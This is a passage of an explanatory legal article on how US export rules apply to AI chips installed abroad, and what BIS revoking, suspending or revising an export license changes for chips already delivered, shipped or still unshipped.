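# Legal effect of revoking export licenses for AI chips already installed abroad

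## Which US export rules follow an AI chip after it leaves the United States?

US export controls restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. They cover the most powerful AI chips, and many sales of those chips abroad need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS issues these licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 15 CFR parts 730 to 774, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS can also revoke a license. Revocation stops the export of chips that have not yet shipped, but its effect on chips already running in a data center abroad depends on which parts of the EAR still apply to the chips and to the people who own, run and service them.

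### What a license is and who is named on it

An export license authorizes a specific transaction, defined by its items, quantity, recipient, and purpose. Most trade doesn't require one. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the EAR's general prohibitions, a person may proceed without a license unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on the item's classification, destination, end user, and end use, and on certain conduct, such as financing a weapons project. Items are classified by their code on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers built around them have 4A090. Related codes ending in ".z" cover chips and servers that also fall under another entry on the list.

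The seller or shipper normally applies for the export license. Under § 748.4 of the EAR, only a person in the United States may apply for a license to export from the United States, but a foreign company may apply for one to move goods between two foreign countries. The application names the other parties. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the goods, and the end user is the party abroad who receives and finally uses them. One company can be both. Some transactions also involve a purchaser who only pays and an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, who only handles the shipment.

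A chip or server vendor typically holds the export license, and the foreign data center operator that houses the chips is named on it as consignee or end user. BIS can write conditions into the license that concern both companies, such as reporting duties, security measures or a ban on certain customers.

Companies can also lawfully ship chips abroad without a license. The regulations require no license for many destinations, and Part 740 of the EAR contains license exceptions, which are standing permissions for any transaction that meets published terms. If a data center got its chips in either of these ways, BIS has no license to revoke. To restrict those chips, BIS would have to change a rule or a list, or issue an order against someone.

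### Why a chip made in Taiwan is under American rules

An item under American export jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734* applies this term to everything physically in the United States, all items of US origin "wherever located", foreign-made items with enough controlled American content, and certain foreign-made items produced with the help of American technology. A typical AI processor is designed by an American company and made in a Taiwanese factory, so it matters which of these grounds applies.

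US origin is the simplest and most durable ground for jurisdiction. The phrase "wherever located" contains no time limit and no exception for goods that a foreign buyer has paid for. A processor fabricated in Arizona would qualify as US-origin, but it is not clear that one fabricated in Taiwan would.

American content is a matter of arithmetic. A foreign-made product is outside the EAR on this ground if controlled US-origin parts make up no more than a *de minimis* share of its value: 25 percent for most destinations, 10 percent for a short list of embargoed or terrorism-listed ones such as Iran. Suppose a Taiwanese firm builds a server worth $300,000 with $60,000 of controlled American-made parts. The share is 20 percent, and a shipment to the UAE falls below the line. The processors are the most valuable thing in the box, but if they came from a Taiwanese factory they would generally not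 count as US-origin content at all. (For some items there is no threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new one: traders cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule when they know that the chips are for a data center serving Chinese companies on a large scale.)

For most AI chips, the rule that matters most is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, § 734.9(h). It has a product test and a destination test. An item passes the product test if it has one of the advanced computing codes and meets either of two conditions. It must be the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it must come from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is the direct product of listed American technology or software. Leading chip factories all depend on American tools, so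 in practice an advanced AI processor passes the product test wherever its maker is.

The destination test is met if someone knows that the item is going to "any location worldwide". Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* points out that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Because the test covers the whole world, the knowledge requirement excludes few cases.

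Under the text of the EAR, US-origin chips remain subject to the regulations after delivery. The better reading, inferred from the structure of the rules, is that foreign-made AI chips also remain subject to them for as long as BIS controls chips of their kind. General Prohibition Three, which enforces the direct product rules, covers transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments between countries, and that would make little sense if the chips left the EAR on arrival. An operator might argue that an installed server no longer meets the destination test because it is not "destined" anywhere, but this argument looks weak.

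Under Part 734, an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Being subject to the EAR also does not give US officials the power to enter a foreign building. BIS may carry out checks abroad after shipment under § 734.11, but its officers are to follow the host government's laws as far as possible.

### Three events and one continuing activity

Most license requirements in the EAR apply to one of three acts. An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States (§ 734.13). A reexport takes place when someone sends an item that is subject to the EAR between two foreign countries (§ 734.14). An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country (§ 734.16). The definitions also cover other acts. For example, showing controlled technology to a foreign national or transferring ownership of a satellite can count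 as an export.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers are events that end once they are complete. Running a chip continues for years, and it is not one of these events as long as the same user puts the chip to the same use in the same country. What revocation can do to installed chips depends on this difference, because a license authorizes an event. If the event is complete before BIS revokes the license, it is not clear what BIS can forbid by revoking it.

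BIS long held that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014. The November 2026 rule narrows the position by treating a switch to certain customers as a change of end use, so an event again triggers the rule.

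The rules also cover software keys supplied while a machine is in use. Under § 734.19(b), a key that lets a customer use a piece of hardware, or renews the right to use it, has the same classification as the hardware, and an authorization for the hardware covers its keys. But if BIS imposes a license requirement after delivery, for example by adding the user to the Entity List (its list of foreign parties who may not receive items subject to the EAR without a license), each later key also needs a license. A server that depends on renewed keys is therefore more exposed to new license requirements.

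### The ten general prohibitions

Section 736.2 gathers the EAR's bans into ten general prohibitions. Four of them matter most for chips that are already installed.

| No. | What it forbids | Key for installed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Exporting or reexporting controlled items to listed countries without a license | |
| Two | Reexporting foreign-made items with more than *de minimis* US content without a required license | |
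| Three | Reexporting or transferring foreign direct products without a required license | |
| Four | Doing anything that a denial order prohibits | **Yes** |
| Five | Knowingly supplying a prohibited end use or end user without a license | **Yes** |
| Six | Supplying embargoed destinations without a license | |
| Seven | Support by US persons for weapons proliferation and certain military-intelligence users | |
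| Eight | Shipping through certain transit countries without authorization | |
| Nine | Violating an order, or the terms and conditions of a license or license exception | **Yes** |
| Ten | Dealing with, using or servicing an item while knowing of a violation connected with it | **Yes** |

Prohibitions One, Two, Three, Six and Eight apply only when an item is shipped or transferred. So does Prohibition Five, but a change of end use or end user counts as a transfer even if the chips stay where they are. Prohibition Four depends on the wording of a denial order, which BIS uses to bar a named party from transactions in items subject to the EAR. These orders can bind foreign persons and cover dealings within a single country. Prohibition Nine makes license conditions enforceable, and those conditions can cover an operator's conduct long after delivery.

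General Prohibition Ten is the only general prohibition whose own text lists "use" among the acts it bars, along with "store" and "service". It comes closest to a rule against running a chip, but it applies only when there is a violation connected with the item, and a lawful delivery is not a violation. It also bars anyone from relying on a license after notice that BIS has suspended or revoked it. No license exception overrides General Prohibitions Four, Nine or Ten.

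### Who needs a license in December 2026

BIS sorts countries into groups, and the license map follows them. Group A:5 holds the most favored countries and A:6 a second favored tier. Group D holds the countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. Advanced AI chips, and the servers that contain them, now need a license in these cases:

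- **Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5**, except for countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia needs licenses because it is in D:4.
- **The United Arab Emirates**, on special terms. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule of July 10, 2026, BIS moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5 but kept the license requirement for AI chips unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved entities in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. These are Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. As Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* stresses, the better country group does not by itself free the chips.
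- **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil**, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added on November 19 because of the risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipper meets reporting duties.
- **Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau**, wherever the recipient is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this requirement to November 2023. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a license although a German firm next door does not.
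- **Data centers anywhere** that will give such companies remote access to a large amount of computing power, also under the November rule.

Elsewhere, such as in Germany or Japan, a buyer can generally receive the chips without a license, subject to the EAR's controls on end uses and end users. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) described the rules this way in July, before BIS added the five countries. Where a license is required, BIS may still grant one. BIS has generally presumed that it will deny applications for China, but its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review.

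Older descriptions of this map often differ because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to require a license for AI chips worldwide, with three tiers of countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that no replacement was coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

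For eighteen months, § 742.6 contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS applied only to the D groups and to companies with Chinese or similar parents, plus, from July 2026, to the UAE. Many chips reached Malaysia or Brazil without a license in that period, and the new requirement for those countries applies to later shipments and transfers. The November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster notes, kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule and a license exception for the manufacture of advanced chips. BIS therefore keeps jurisdiction over AI chips even in countries where it requires no license.

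### One server, from factory to data hall

Imagine a server with eight processors, bound for an Emirati data center company that is not in Supplement No. 8.

The chip starts as design files in California, and sending them to a foundry in Taiwan is an export of technology under § 734.13. The finished processors are subject to the EAR under § 734.9(h) as soon as they are made, even though they have never been in the United States. The foundry must also account for a presumption that advanced logic chips leaving a foundry or packaging plant belong to the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, unless the designer or packager meets set criteria. BIS (2026) kept this presumption in an April rule.

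A Taiwanese manufacturer then builds the processors into a server. Transferring them to the manufacturer is an in-country transfer under § 734.16 if it changes the end user or end use, but it needs no license because Taiwan is outside the country groups that require one. A license would be needed if, for example, the manufacturer had a Chinese parent company. If the assembly plant were in Malaysia, shipping the processors there after November 19 would require a license unless an exception applied or the manufacturer had an American parent company.

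Flying the server from Taipei to Abu Dhabi is a reexport under § 734.14. General Prohibition Three applies and the recipient is not an approved entity, so the reexport requires a license. BIS grants one with conditions. Technicians then install the server, and the operator switches it on.

Once an AI chip is installed abroad, its day-to-day use involves no export, reexport or in-country transfer. The license conditions still apply through General Prohibition Nine. General Prohibition Four would also apply if the operator became subject to a denial order, and General Prohibition Ten would apply if there were evidence that someone had lied on the license application. If the vendor sends a new software key from the United States, that is an export, and § 734.19(b) applies.

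Selling the server to another company in Dubai would be an in-country transfer, even if it never left its rack. A contract to rent most of the hall to a Chinese developer might also be one. Trucking the server to Riyadh would be a reexport to a D:4 country. Sending it back to California would be neither a reexport nor an in-country transfer, because § 734.14 covers only movement between foreign countries. Shipping it out again after a repair would be a new export.

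## What does revoking, suspending or amending a license change?

Revoking an export license has little effect on chips that have already arrived, because no provision on revocation requires anyone to return them or switch them off. The main provision, § 750.8 of the EAR (in BIS's *Part 750*), is only two paragraphs long. Most of the legal uncertainty comes from what it omits, such as what BIS may "revise" in a license after the last chip has arrived.

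### Section 750.8, clause by clause

Under the first sentence of § 750.8(a), BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license for an export or reexport, "in whole or in part, without notice". Revocation ends a license, suspension withdraws it for a time, and revision changes its terms. Because BIS can act "in part", it can strike one customer or one chip model from a license and leave the rest in force. (The sentence omits licenses for in-country transfers, but little seems to turn on this. The eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* applies the same powers to "all licenses".)

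The words "without notice" matter because § 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an American agency to warn a license holder in writing before revoking a license. ECRA exempts BIS from this requirement in 50 U.S.C. § 4821.

BIS does revoke licenses abruptly. On May 7, 2024, the Commerce Department told Intel and Qualcomm that it was revoking licenses for sales to the Chinese company Huawei, effective immediately. In a filing quoted in eeNews Europe's *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on IC sales to Huawei*, Intel kept its quarterly revenue forecast of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion but expected to land below the midpoint, which reflects a loss of future sales.

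Revoking a license can stop any chip that has not yet shipped, and there may be many of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the records mark these entries "Approved, not shipped". BIS could cancel whatever part of that total is still unshipped without affecting installed chips.

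The second sentence of § 750.8(a) lets BIS revoke any license in which a person convicted under certain export and security statutes has an interest. In 2016, for example, BIS denied Ali Khanaman Mohammadi export privileges for ten years and revoked every license in which Mohammadi had an interest at the time of the conviction (*In the Matter of Ali Khanaman Mohammadi*).

The rest of the paragraph covers goods in transit. BIS may need to stop a shipment or transaction "at any stage in the process", and it may order a shipment already en route to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. Section 750.8(b) requires the license holder to keep its records. An earlier version, which LegalFix reproduces, required the holder to return the license document after a revocation, but not the goods.

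### Which goods BIS can order back

The details of a return order are in BIS's *§ 758.8 Return or unloading of cargo*. Enforcement officials may order a carrier to do one of three things:

- unload the shipment and make it available for inspection
- return it to the United States
- unload it at a port of call and place it under bond, so that it cannot enter any foreign country's commerce without BIS approval

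"Carrier" here includes the owner, charterer or master of a ship, anyone else in charge of a vehicle or aircraft, and any connecting carrier, whether in the United States or abroad. A trucking firm that takes servers from the port of Jeddah to a data hall is therefore a carrier, but the operator who unpacks them is not. So the power to order a return appears to end when the carrier hands over the goods.

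Section 750.8(a) still refers to the Export Administration Act, which Congress mostly repealed in 2018. This probably does not weaken the power over goods in transit, because in *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020) BIS rewrote § 758.8 to reflect current law.

Neither § 750.8 nor § 758.8 provides for the return of goods after delivery. Part 750 does address return in its rule on temporary exports. If a company with a temporary export license decides not to bring the goods back, it must apply for another license to dispose of them (§ 750.7(h)(1)). Such a license provides for return from the start, but an ordinary license for data center chips does not unless BIS adds return as a condition.

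Section 4820 of ECRA also lets BIS seize controlled items, and the government may then seek their forfeiture. But BIS has this power "in order to enforce" the statute, and it is not obvious what BIS would be enforcing if it seized a chip that arrived under a valid license and has stayed within its terms.

### Why BIS dropped the need for a violation

Until 2011, BIS could revoke a license without notice only when it knew that someone had violated the EAR or was about to. Chan Robles, an online law library, still carries the old wording. *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) deleted this knowledge requirement. BIS wanted the rule to match § 740.2(b), which already let it withdraw license exceptions without a violation. It also wanted to be able "to prevent licensed export transactions" in which the United States might later acquire an interest, including a foreign policy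 interest.

This reason applies only to future deliveries, since nobody can prevent one that has already happened. BIS similarly said it skipped public comment because a delay might allow exports that the United States had an interest in preventing, and it did not mention goods already abroad. Section 764.6 also suggests that revocation is aimed at future conduct, because it lists revocation as a "protective" measure alongside temporary denial orders, which BIS issues to prevent imminent violations.

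I would not rest an operator's whole case on this, though.

The operative text has no such limit, and an agency's stated reason for an amendment does not override the words of the rule. The phrase "revision, suspension, or revocation" is older than the 2011 amendment, which changed when BIS may act but left open the consequences for goods already delivered.

### What expiry implies about revocation

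Most licenses end without anyone revoking them. They generally last four years (§ 750.7(g)) and cover a fixed quantity and dollar value. Once the holder has shipped the full quantity, it may ship no more under that license (§ 750.11(a)). Under BIS's *Part 758*, goods must leave their last American port by midnight on the expiry date, with some allowance for cargo already aboard or waiting on the pier. Goods that leave in time can arrive weeks after the license expires.

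When a license expires, as when it is revoked, the operator is left holding chips without a valid license. If running a chip required a valid license, every operator would have to renew after four years or shut down. Part 750 contains no such duty, and its grounds for extending a license mostly concern long projects and late shipments. This suggests that a license authorizes a delivery, not a period of use. If so, revocation does not remove any permission to use the chips, although General Prohibition Ten raises separate questions about continued use.

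Some parts of a license outlast delivery, most importantly its conditions. Under § 750.7(i), exporters who have shipped, and foreign consignees who agreed to the conditions, stop being bound once the items qualify for a license exception or no longer need a license. This clearly implies that they are bound until then. Revocation is not one of the events that release them, so the conditions on delivered chips probably survive it. An operator could argue that a revoked license has no terms left to violate, but then revocation would oddly free the operator from its reporting and security duties. BIS can avoid the problem by revoking only the part of the license that covers unshipped items.

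A license can also allow chips to move after delivery. If it lists several end users by name and location, § 750.7(c)(1)(ix) generally allows transfers among them without a replacement license. Revocation presumably ends this permission. An operator that planned to move servers between two named affiliates would then need new authorization wherever the EAR require a license for the transfer.

Suspension has the same effects while it lasts. Nothing in § 750.7(g) pauses the four-year validity period during a suspension, so a long one could use up much of a license's remaining life.

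### Licenses obtained by false statements

By contrast, a license is "void as of the date of issuance" under § 750.7(a)(2) if the application or its supporting documents contained a false or misleading representation, or if someone falsified or concealed a material fact. BIS added these words in its 2020 rule and described them as a clarification, consistent with language already in § 748.4(d).

Suppose a vendor ships chips in March under a license that BIS revokes in December. The March shipment was licensed when it took place, and revocation does not change that. Now suppose the vendor's license application included a document in which the buyer hid its Chinese parent company. The license was void from the start, so the March shipment was a violation when it took place if it required a license.

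That past violation makes this route stronger than revocation. It exposes the parties to penalties for the original delivery. It also triggers General Prohibition Ten, so anyone who knows of the violation risks committing another by using, servicing or selling the chips. And it gives BIS a much firmer basis for seizing the chips if it can reach them. However, § 750.7(a)(2) does not require anyone to send the chips back.

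The rule can also apply to an innocent party, because the text has no exception for a vendor that passed on a customer's lie in good faith, or for an operator that did not know what the vendor had written. The text is less clear about how serious the falsehood must be. The word "material" qualifies the concealed fact but not the false representation, so a literal reading might include a trivial error. But BIS's 2020 explanation referred to a license obtained "based on" a false statement, which suggests that the statement must have mattered to the decision.

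If an operator truthfully says that it plans to serve only local customers and changes its mind two years later, it may violate a license condition or make an unlicensed in-country transfer, but the original license is not void. If it planned to serve the forbidden customers all along, its statement was false and the license was probably void. BIS would have to prove what the operator intended when it applied, which may be difficult.

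### Can BIS revise a license after the last delivery?

The license holder normally initiates changes to a license. Part 750 lists small changes that need no approval, such as a lower price or a new address in the same country. For most other changes, the holder must apply for a replacement license and then keep both licenses. Under § 750.8(a), however, BIS can impose a revision.

Revising a license is straightforward while some chips remain unshipped, because BIS can cut the quantity or attach new conditions to future deliveries. Once all the chips have shipped, BIS can revise only the conditions that still apply and the permission to move chips among named users. The dispute is over whether BIS could also add a duty the license never contained, such as an order to shut the chips down or send them back.

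BIS would have a respectable argument. Section 750.8(a) applies to "all licenses" and makes no exception for used ones. The chips are still subject to the EAR, and the existing conditions still bind the operator, so the license has not lost all effect. ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(5), lets the Commerce Department impose conditions on foreign persons "with respect to" licenses and sets no deadline for doing so. The same section authorizes compliance measures and any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. BIS could add that when the operator accepted the chips, the published rules already let BIS revise licenses.

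The argument against starts with what Congress allowed BIS to regulate. Under § 4812(b), the government regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers by both Americans and foreigners. Its separate power over "activities" covers only US persons, and only when the activities are connected with certain weapons, nuclear projects and foreign military, security or intelligence services. A Saudi company running its own servers is not exporting, reexporting or transferring anything. Congress used the words "use", "operation" and "maintenance" elsewhere in ECRA, but in a provision on weapons-related work by US persons. A clause about conditions on export licenses is a weak basis for a general power over the operation of chips abroad.

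An older law on private remote-sensing satellites, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative authority of Secretary*, expressly provided for shutdowns by letting the Commerce Department ask a court to "terminate licensed operations on an immediate basis". That license covered operating a satellite, so ending the license meant ending the operation. ECRA's licensing and enforcement provisions have no equivalent wording. They mention suspending and revoking licenses, but "revision" appears only in BIS's regulations.

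Part 750 is also hard to reconcile with new duties imposed after delivery. Section 750.7(i) refers to foreign consignees who "have agreed" to conditions, and § 750.4(b) lets BIS pause an application while the foreign parties consider changes to it, so agreement comes before the license. Section 750.7(i) also releases consignees from old conditions when the rules loosen, but no matching provision adds conditions when the rules tighten.

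There is little evidence from practice. BIS said in its *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) that the new standard wording it introduced in December 2014 did not affect licenses issued earlier. But that change mainly removed redundant conditions, so BIS had little reason to apply it retroactively. In 2018 BIS began to require annual updates from employers licensed to share controlled technology with foreign staff. The law firm Procopio reported that the condition would also apply to licenses renewed after July 2018. A license holder can refuse new terms at renewal, but an operator with installed chips would not have that chance.

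BIS could probably tighten an existing duty, for example by requiring monthly reports instead of quarterly ones. A new order to shut down or return the chips looks much harder to defend. Both conclusions are inferences, not settled law. Neither the regulations nor BIS's explanations of the 2011 and 2020 amendments cite a court ruling or a published BIS decision on the point. A lack of published decisions would be weak evidence that BIS has never revised a completed license, because § 4820(h) generally keeps licenses and license decisions confidential.

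BIS can avoid most of this dispute by including a condition in the original license that requires the operator to stop using the chips when BIS gives notice. The operator then accepts that duty with the license, and General Prohibition Nine makes it enforceable.

### A license for 10,000 chips, revoked today

Suppose an American vendor has a license to export 10,000 chips to a data center operator in Saudi Arabia. The operator has installed 6,000, another 1,000 are at sea, and 3,000 are in a warehouse in California. The license has the usual reporting and security conditions but no shutdown or return clause, and BIS revokes it today.

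| Chips | If the license was valid until today | If false statements made it void from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in California | The vendor needs a new license to ship them | The same |
| 1,000 at sea | BIS can order the carrier to return, unload or hold them | The same, and their export was already a violation |
| 6,000 installed | No duty to return them or stop using them; existing conditions probably continue | Their export was a violation, and General Prohibition Ten restricts anyone who knows of it |

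The 1,000 chips at sea are the most urgent for BIS, because its power to order them back probably ends on delivery. If the ship docks tonight, BIS can still send an order to the trucking firm that collects the containers, but it has to find the firm first. The vendor should not wait for an order. It could argue that the export was complete when the chips left under a valid license, but under § 750.8(a) BIS can still stop a shipment en route, and General Prohibition Ten bars reliance on a license after notice of its revocation.

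BIS would first check the operator's reports and the original application for the 6,000 installed chips, since a broken condition or a false statement would give it more power than the revocation did. If it found neither, the 3,000 chips in California would be its best means of pressure. BIS could offer a new license for them if the operator accepted a shutdown clause covering all the chips in the building.

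## Is it unlawful to keep running chips that were lawfully delivered?

Continuing to run the chips is probably lawful if the operator changes nothing. A company that runs the same chips at the same site for the same customers does nothing that requires a license under the EAR, so revocation does not by itself oblige it to stop. This is an inference from the text of the regulations and is not settled law. Use can still become unlawful if the operator knows of a violation connected with the chips, or if a license condition that still applies after delivery forbids it.

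### Why use alone needs no license

An in-country transfer is the only event that could require a license for a chip that stays in its rack in Riyadh. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* limits the term to a change in end use or end user, and here neither changes.

Revoking a license changes the legal status of an end use, but the use itself stays the same. A data center that trains Arabic language models before and after revocation has the same end use throughout. This remains true even though § 750.7(a)(1) ties each license to the end uses described in the application, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might cite to argue that revocation turns an authorized end use into an unauthorized one. There is also no separate permission to operate the chips that BIS could take back.

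A published BIS interpretation, in § 770.3 of the EAR, fits this reading. It concerns a company that has exported equipment and now wants to train the customer's engineers to maintain it. The company can provide normal training, based on the standard manuals, under a license exception. Extra training that only the license authorized may not take place "while the license is suspended or revoked". Training is itself an export of technology, so revocation stops it just as it would stop a shipment. BIS did not say that the customer must switch the equipment off. The interpretation is only modest evidence, though, because BIS was not addressing that question and the example concerns technology for countries in Group D:1.

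BIS has also revoked authorizations in bulk. In 1998, its General Order No. 1 revoked older reexport authorizations that had no expiry date. The order took effect immediately for countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism, and two months later for other countries. It includes instructions for requesting an extension, but none about goods that had already moved.

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also applied the new restrictions to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, even though remote access concerns how chips are used.

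### General Prohibition Ten: a violation, and knowledge of it

General Prohibition Ten covers almost anything a person can do with an item: buying, ordering, selling, lending or financing it; exporting, reexporting, transferring, transporting, forwarding or removing it; and storing, concealing, using, disposing of or servicing it. BIS's *Part 764* repeats the ban in § 764.2(e) and adds negotiations to arrange such acts. The ban comes from ECRA, which has nearly the same list in *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, with an exception for anyone who obtains "valid authorization". BIS states in § 764.7 that the ban includes "a non-U.S. Third Party", so foreign operators are not exempt.

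(General Prohibition Seven also mentions "using", but it concerns US persons who support weapons programs or certain military-intelligence users, whatever has happened to the license.)

These acts breach General Prohibition Ten only if the person knows that a violation "in connection with the item" has occurred, is about to occur or is intended.

Revocation is an act by BIS, not a violation, and it can happen when everyone has followed the rules. Unlike a false statement in the license application, it does not make a past delivery unlawful. BIS also cannot treat continued use as the violation that makes that use unlawful. This would be circular, because General Prohibition Ten forbids use only when some other rule has been or will be broken.

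The ban on relying on a revoked license doesn't make it unlawful to keep running the chips either. An operator relies on a license when it ships or transfers something under it. The operator doesn't need the license to justify having the chips, because their delivery was lawful and is now complete, though BIS could argue otherwise.

The operator's legal position is much worse if there was a violation, even one it had no part in. Suppose the Saudi operator with 6,000 installed chips bought 200 of them from a reseller and learns in June that the reseller had smuggled them. The operator breaches General Prohibition Ten if it keeps using those 200 chips after June, but its earlier use was not a breach because it did not know about the smuggling. The other 5,800 chips should be unaffected, since the violation must be connected with "the item", though BIS might argue for a wider connection if all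 the chips came through one scheme.

An operator may count as knowing of a violation before it is proved. In § 764.5(g), BIS reasons that anyone who has reported their own suspected violation to it, in a voluntary self-disclosure, knows that a violation "may have occurred", and so may need permission to keep using the goods. An operator whose internal audit raises a credible suspicion should therefore not assume that it can wait for proof before seeking permission.

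The violation may not have to be serious, either. Under section 764.5(g)(5), if the only violation is an error in the exporter's electronic export filing with the US government, BIS requires notification and a corrected filing, but not permission, before people resume dealing with the goods. BIS would not need this exception unless it thought a clerical error could otherwise trigger General Prohibition Ten.

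Switching the chips off does not solve the problem, because storing them is also on the list. So are moving them, selling them and disposing of them. An operator that learns its chips were smuggled has two clear ways out under § 764.5(g):

- **Return the chips to the United States.** This requires only notification to BIS's enforcement office.
- **Ask BIS for permission to keep using them.** The request must describe the violation, the chips, the parties and the intended activities. If BIS agrees, future use within the permission is not a violation of § 764.2(e), but the permission does not excuse whatever happened before.

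An innocent operator can also use this procedure, since "any person" may notify BIS of a violation and ask for permission. In practice, the need for permission gives BIS something close to a power to recall the chips without ordering their return. If it refuses, the operator must either return them or break American law.

BIS has granted this kind of permission to a whole country. After the embargo on Libya ended in April 2004, companies wanted to work with American goods that might have been shipped there illegally, which BIS called the "installed base." Section 764.7 let people use and service the less sensitive goods without a license if, within 90 days of starting, they reported how the goods had reached Libya. More sensitive goods needed a license, which BIS was inclined to grant for civilian purposes and refuse for military or police ones. Anyone who had taken part in the original illegal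 shipment could not use the scheme. The rule covers only goods that may have arrived illegally, which is consistent with lawfully delivered goods needing no such permission.

### General Prohibition Nine: conditions that outlast delivery

General Prohibition Nine forbids violating the terms or conditions of a license. Section 764.2(a) also covers failing to do something that a license requires, so an operator can break the rules by doing nothing. Neither provision requires knowledge.

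License conditions usually reach the operator through the vendor. Under § 750.7(d), the Bureau of Industry and Security holds the licensee responsible for every condition except those directed at another party. The licensee must send those conditions to that party in writing and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment. An operator that signed an acknowledgment will find it hard to deny that the conditions bind it.

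An operator that did not know about the condition can argue that it never agreed to it, but that argument may not protect it for long. The vendor's failure to pass on the condition is a violation connected with the chips, and General Prohibition Ten applies once the operator learns of that violation.

License conditions probably survive revocation, so an operator that must report every quarter should assume it must keep reporting after revocation, unless the condition has its own end date. If the rules are later loosened, § 750.7(i) releases the parties only from conditions that would not apply to a shipment made without a license or under a license exception, and the exporter remains liable for earlier violations.

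BIS has also rewritten conditions on licenses it had already issued. Many older licenses restricted shipments to Country Group E:1, the terrorism list, which then included Cuba. When Cuba came off that list in 2015, those restrictions would have stopped covering it. BIS issued General Order No. 3, which revised every such condition still in effect to also cover Group E:2, where Cuba remained. BIS didn't negotiate the change with each licensee, and some of the affected goods may already have been abroad. The order therefore helps BIS argue that it can revise a license after the last delivery. But it preserved an existing limit on where goods could go and didn't require anyone to stop using them.

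Even if a license has no special conditions, the operator may still have to tell BIS about changes. Under § 764.2(g)(2), every statement made to BIS is treated as continuing in effect, and whoever made it must notify BIS in writing as soon as they learn of a change in a material fact or in their intentions. An operator that changes nothing may have nothing to report, but it should keep a copy of what it told BIS.

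### What a shutdown condition would have to say

The usual conditions on reporting, security and customers do not require a shutdown when BIS revokes the license. A condition that did might read like this invented example:

> Within ten days of written notice that BIS has suspended or revoked this license, the end user shall stop operating the licensed items and certify to BIS that it has done so. This duty survives revocation.

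The clause names the end user because § 750.7(d) would otherwise leave the duty with the vendor. The deadline runs from notice because BIS can revoke a license without telling the operator. The last sentence counters the argument that a revoked license has no terms left to violate.

A return clause would need more detail, including a destination, a deadline and who pays the freight. Moving the chips to a warehouse in a third country could require another license. A destruction clause would need a method and some proof, such as a list of serial numbers. Destruction would not suit a suspension, because BIS may lift the suspension a month later.

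Looser wording would cause disputes. If a condition allowed the operator to run the chips "only while this license is valid", the operator would have to shut down when the license expired, even if BIS had no complaint. An operator that promised to "follow all instructions from BIS" could argue that the promise covers only instructions about duties already in the license. Licenses are generally confidential, so outsiders will often not know which wording, if any, an operator accepted.

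Breaching a condition can also make it unlawful to use the chips, even if the condition has nothing to do with use. If the Saudi operator misses a quarterly report, for example, it violates General Prohibition Nine. On a literal reading, General Prohibition Ten then forbids running the chips, because the violation is connected with them and the operator knows about it. Filing the report late does not lift that prohibition, because a violation still "has occurred".

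I doubt that BIS would shut down a data center over one late report. It generally closes disclosures of minor violations within 60 days, either taking no action or sending a warning letter. But if BIS had just revoked the license and wanted the chips turned off, it would have a reason to go through the operator's reports. The exemption for filing errors does not cover a missed report.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

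BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) addressed the continued use of installed AI chips. It concerned chips sold to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau but are located elsewhere.

The doubt arose because BIS had moved the license requirement. It began as an end-user control in § 744.23, but for the most tightly controlled chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into the worldwide requirement in § 742.6. BIS then said it would not enforce that worldwide requirement. A vendor selling servers to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in late 2025 could therefore have believed it needed no license.

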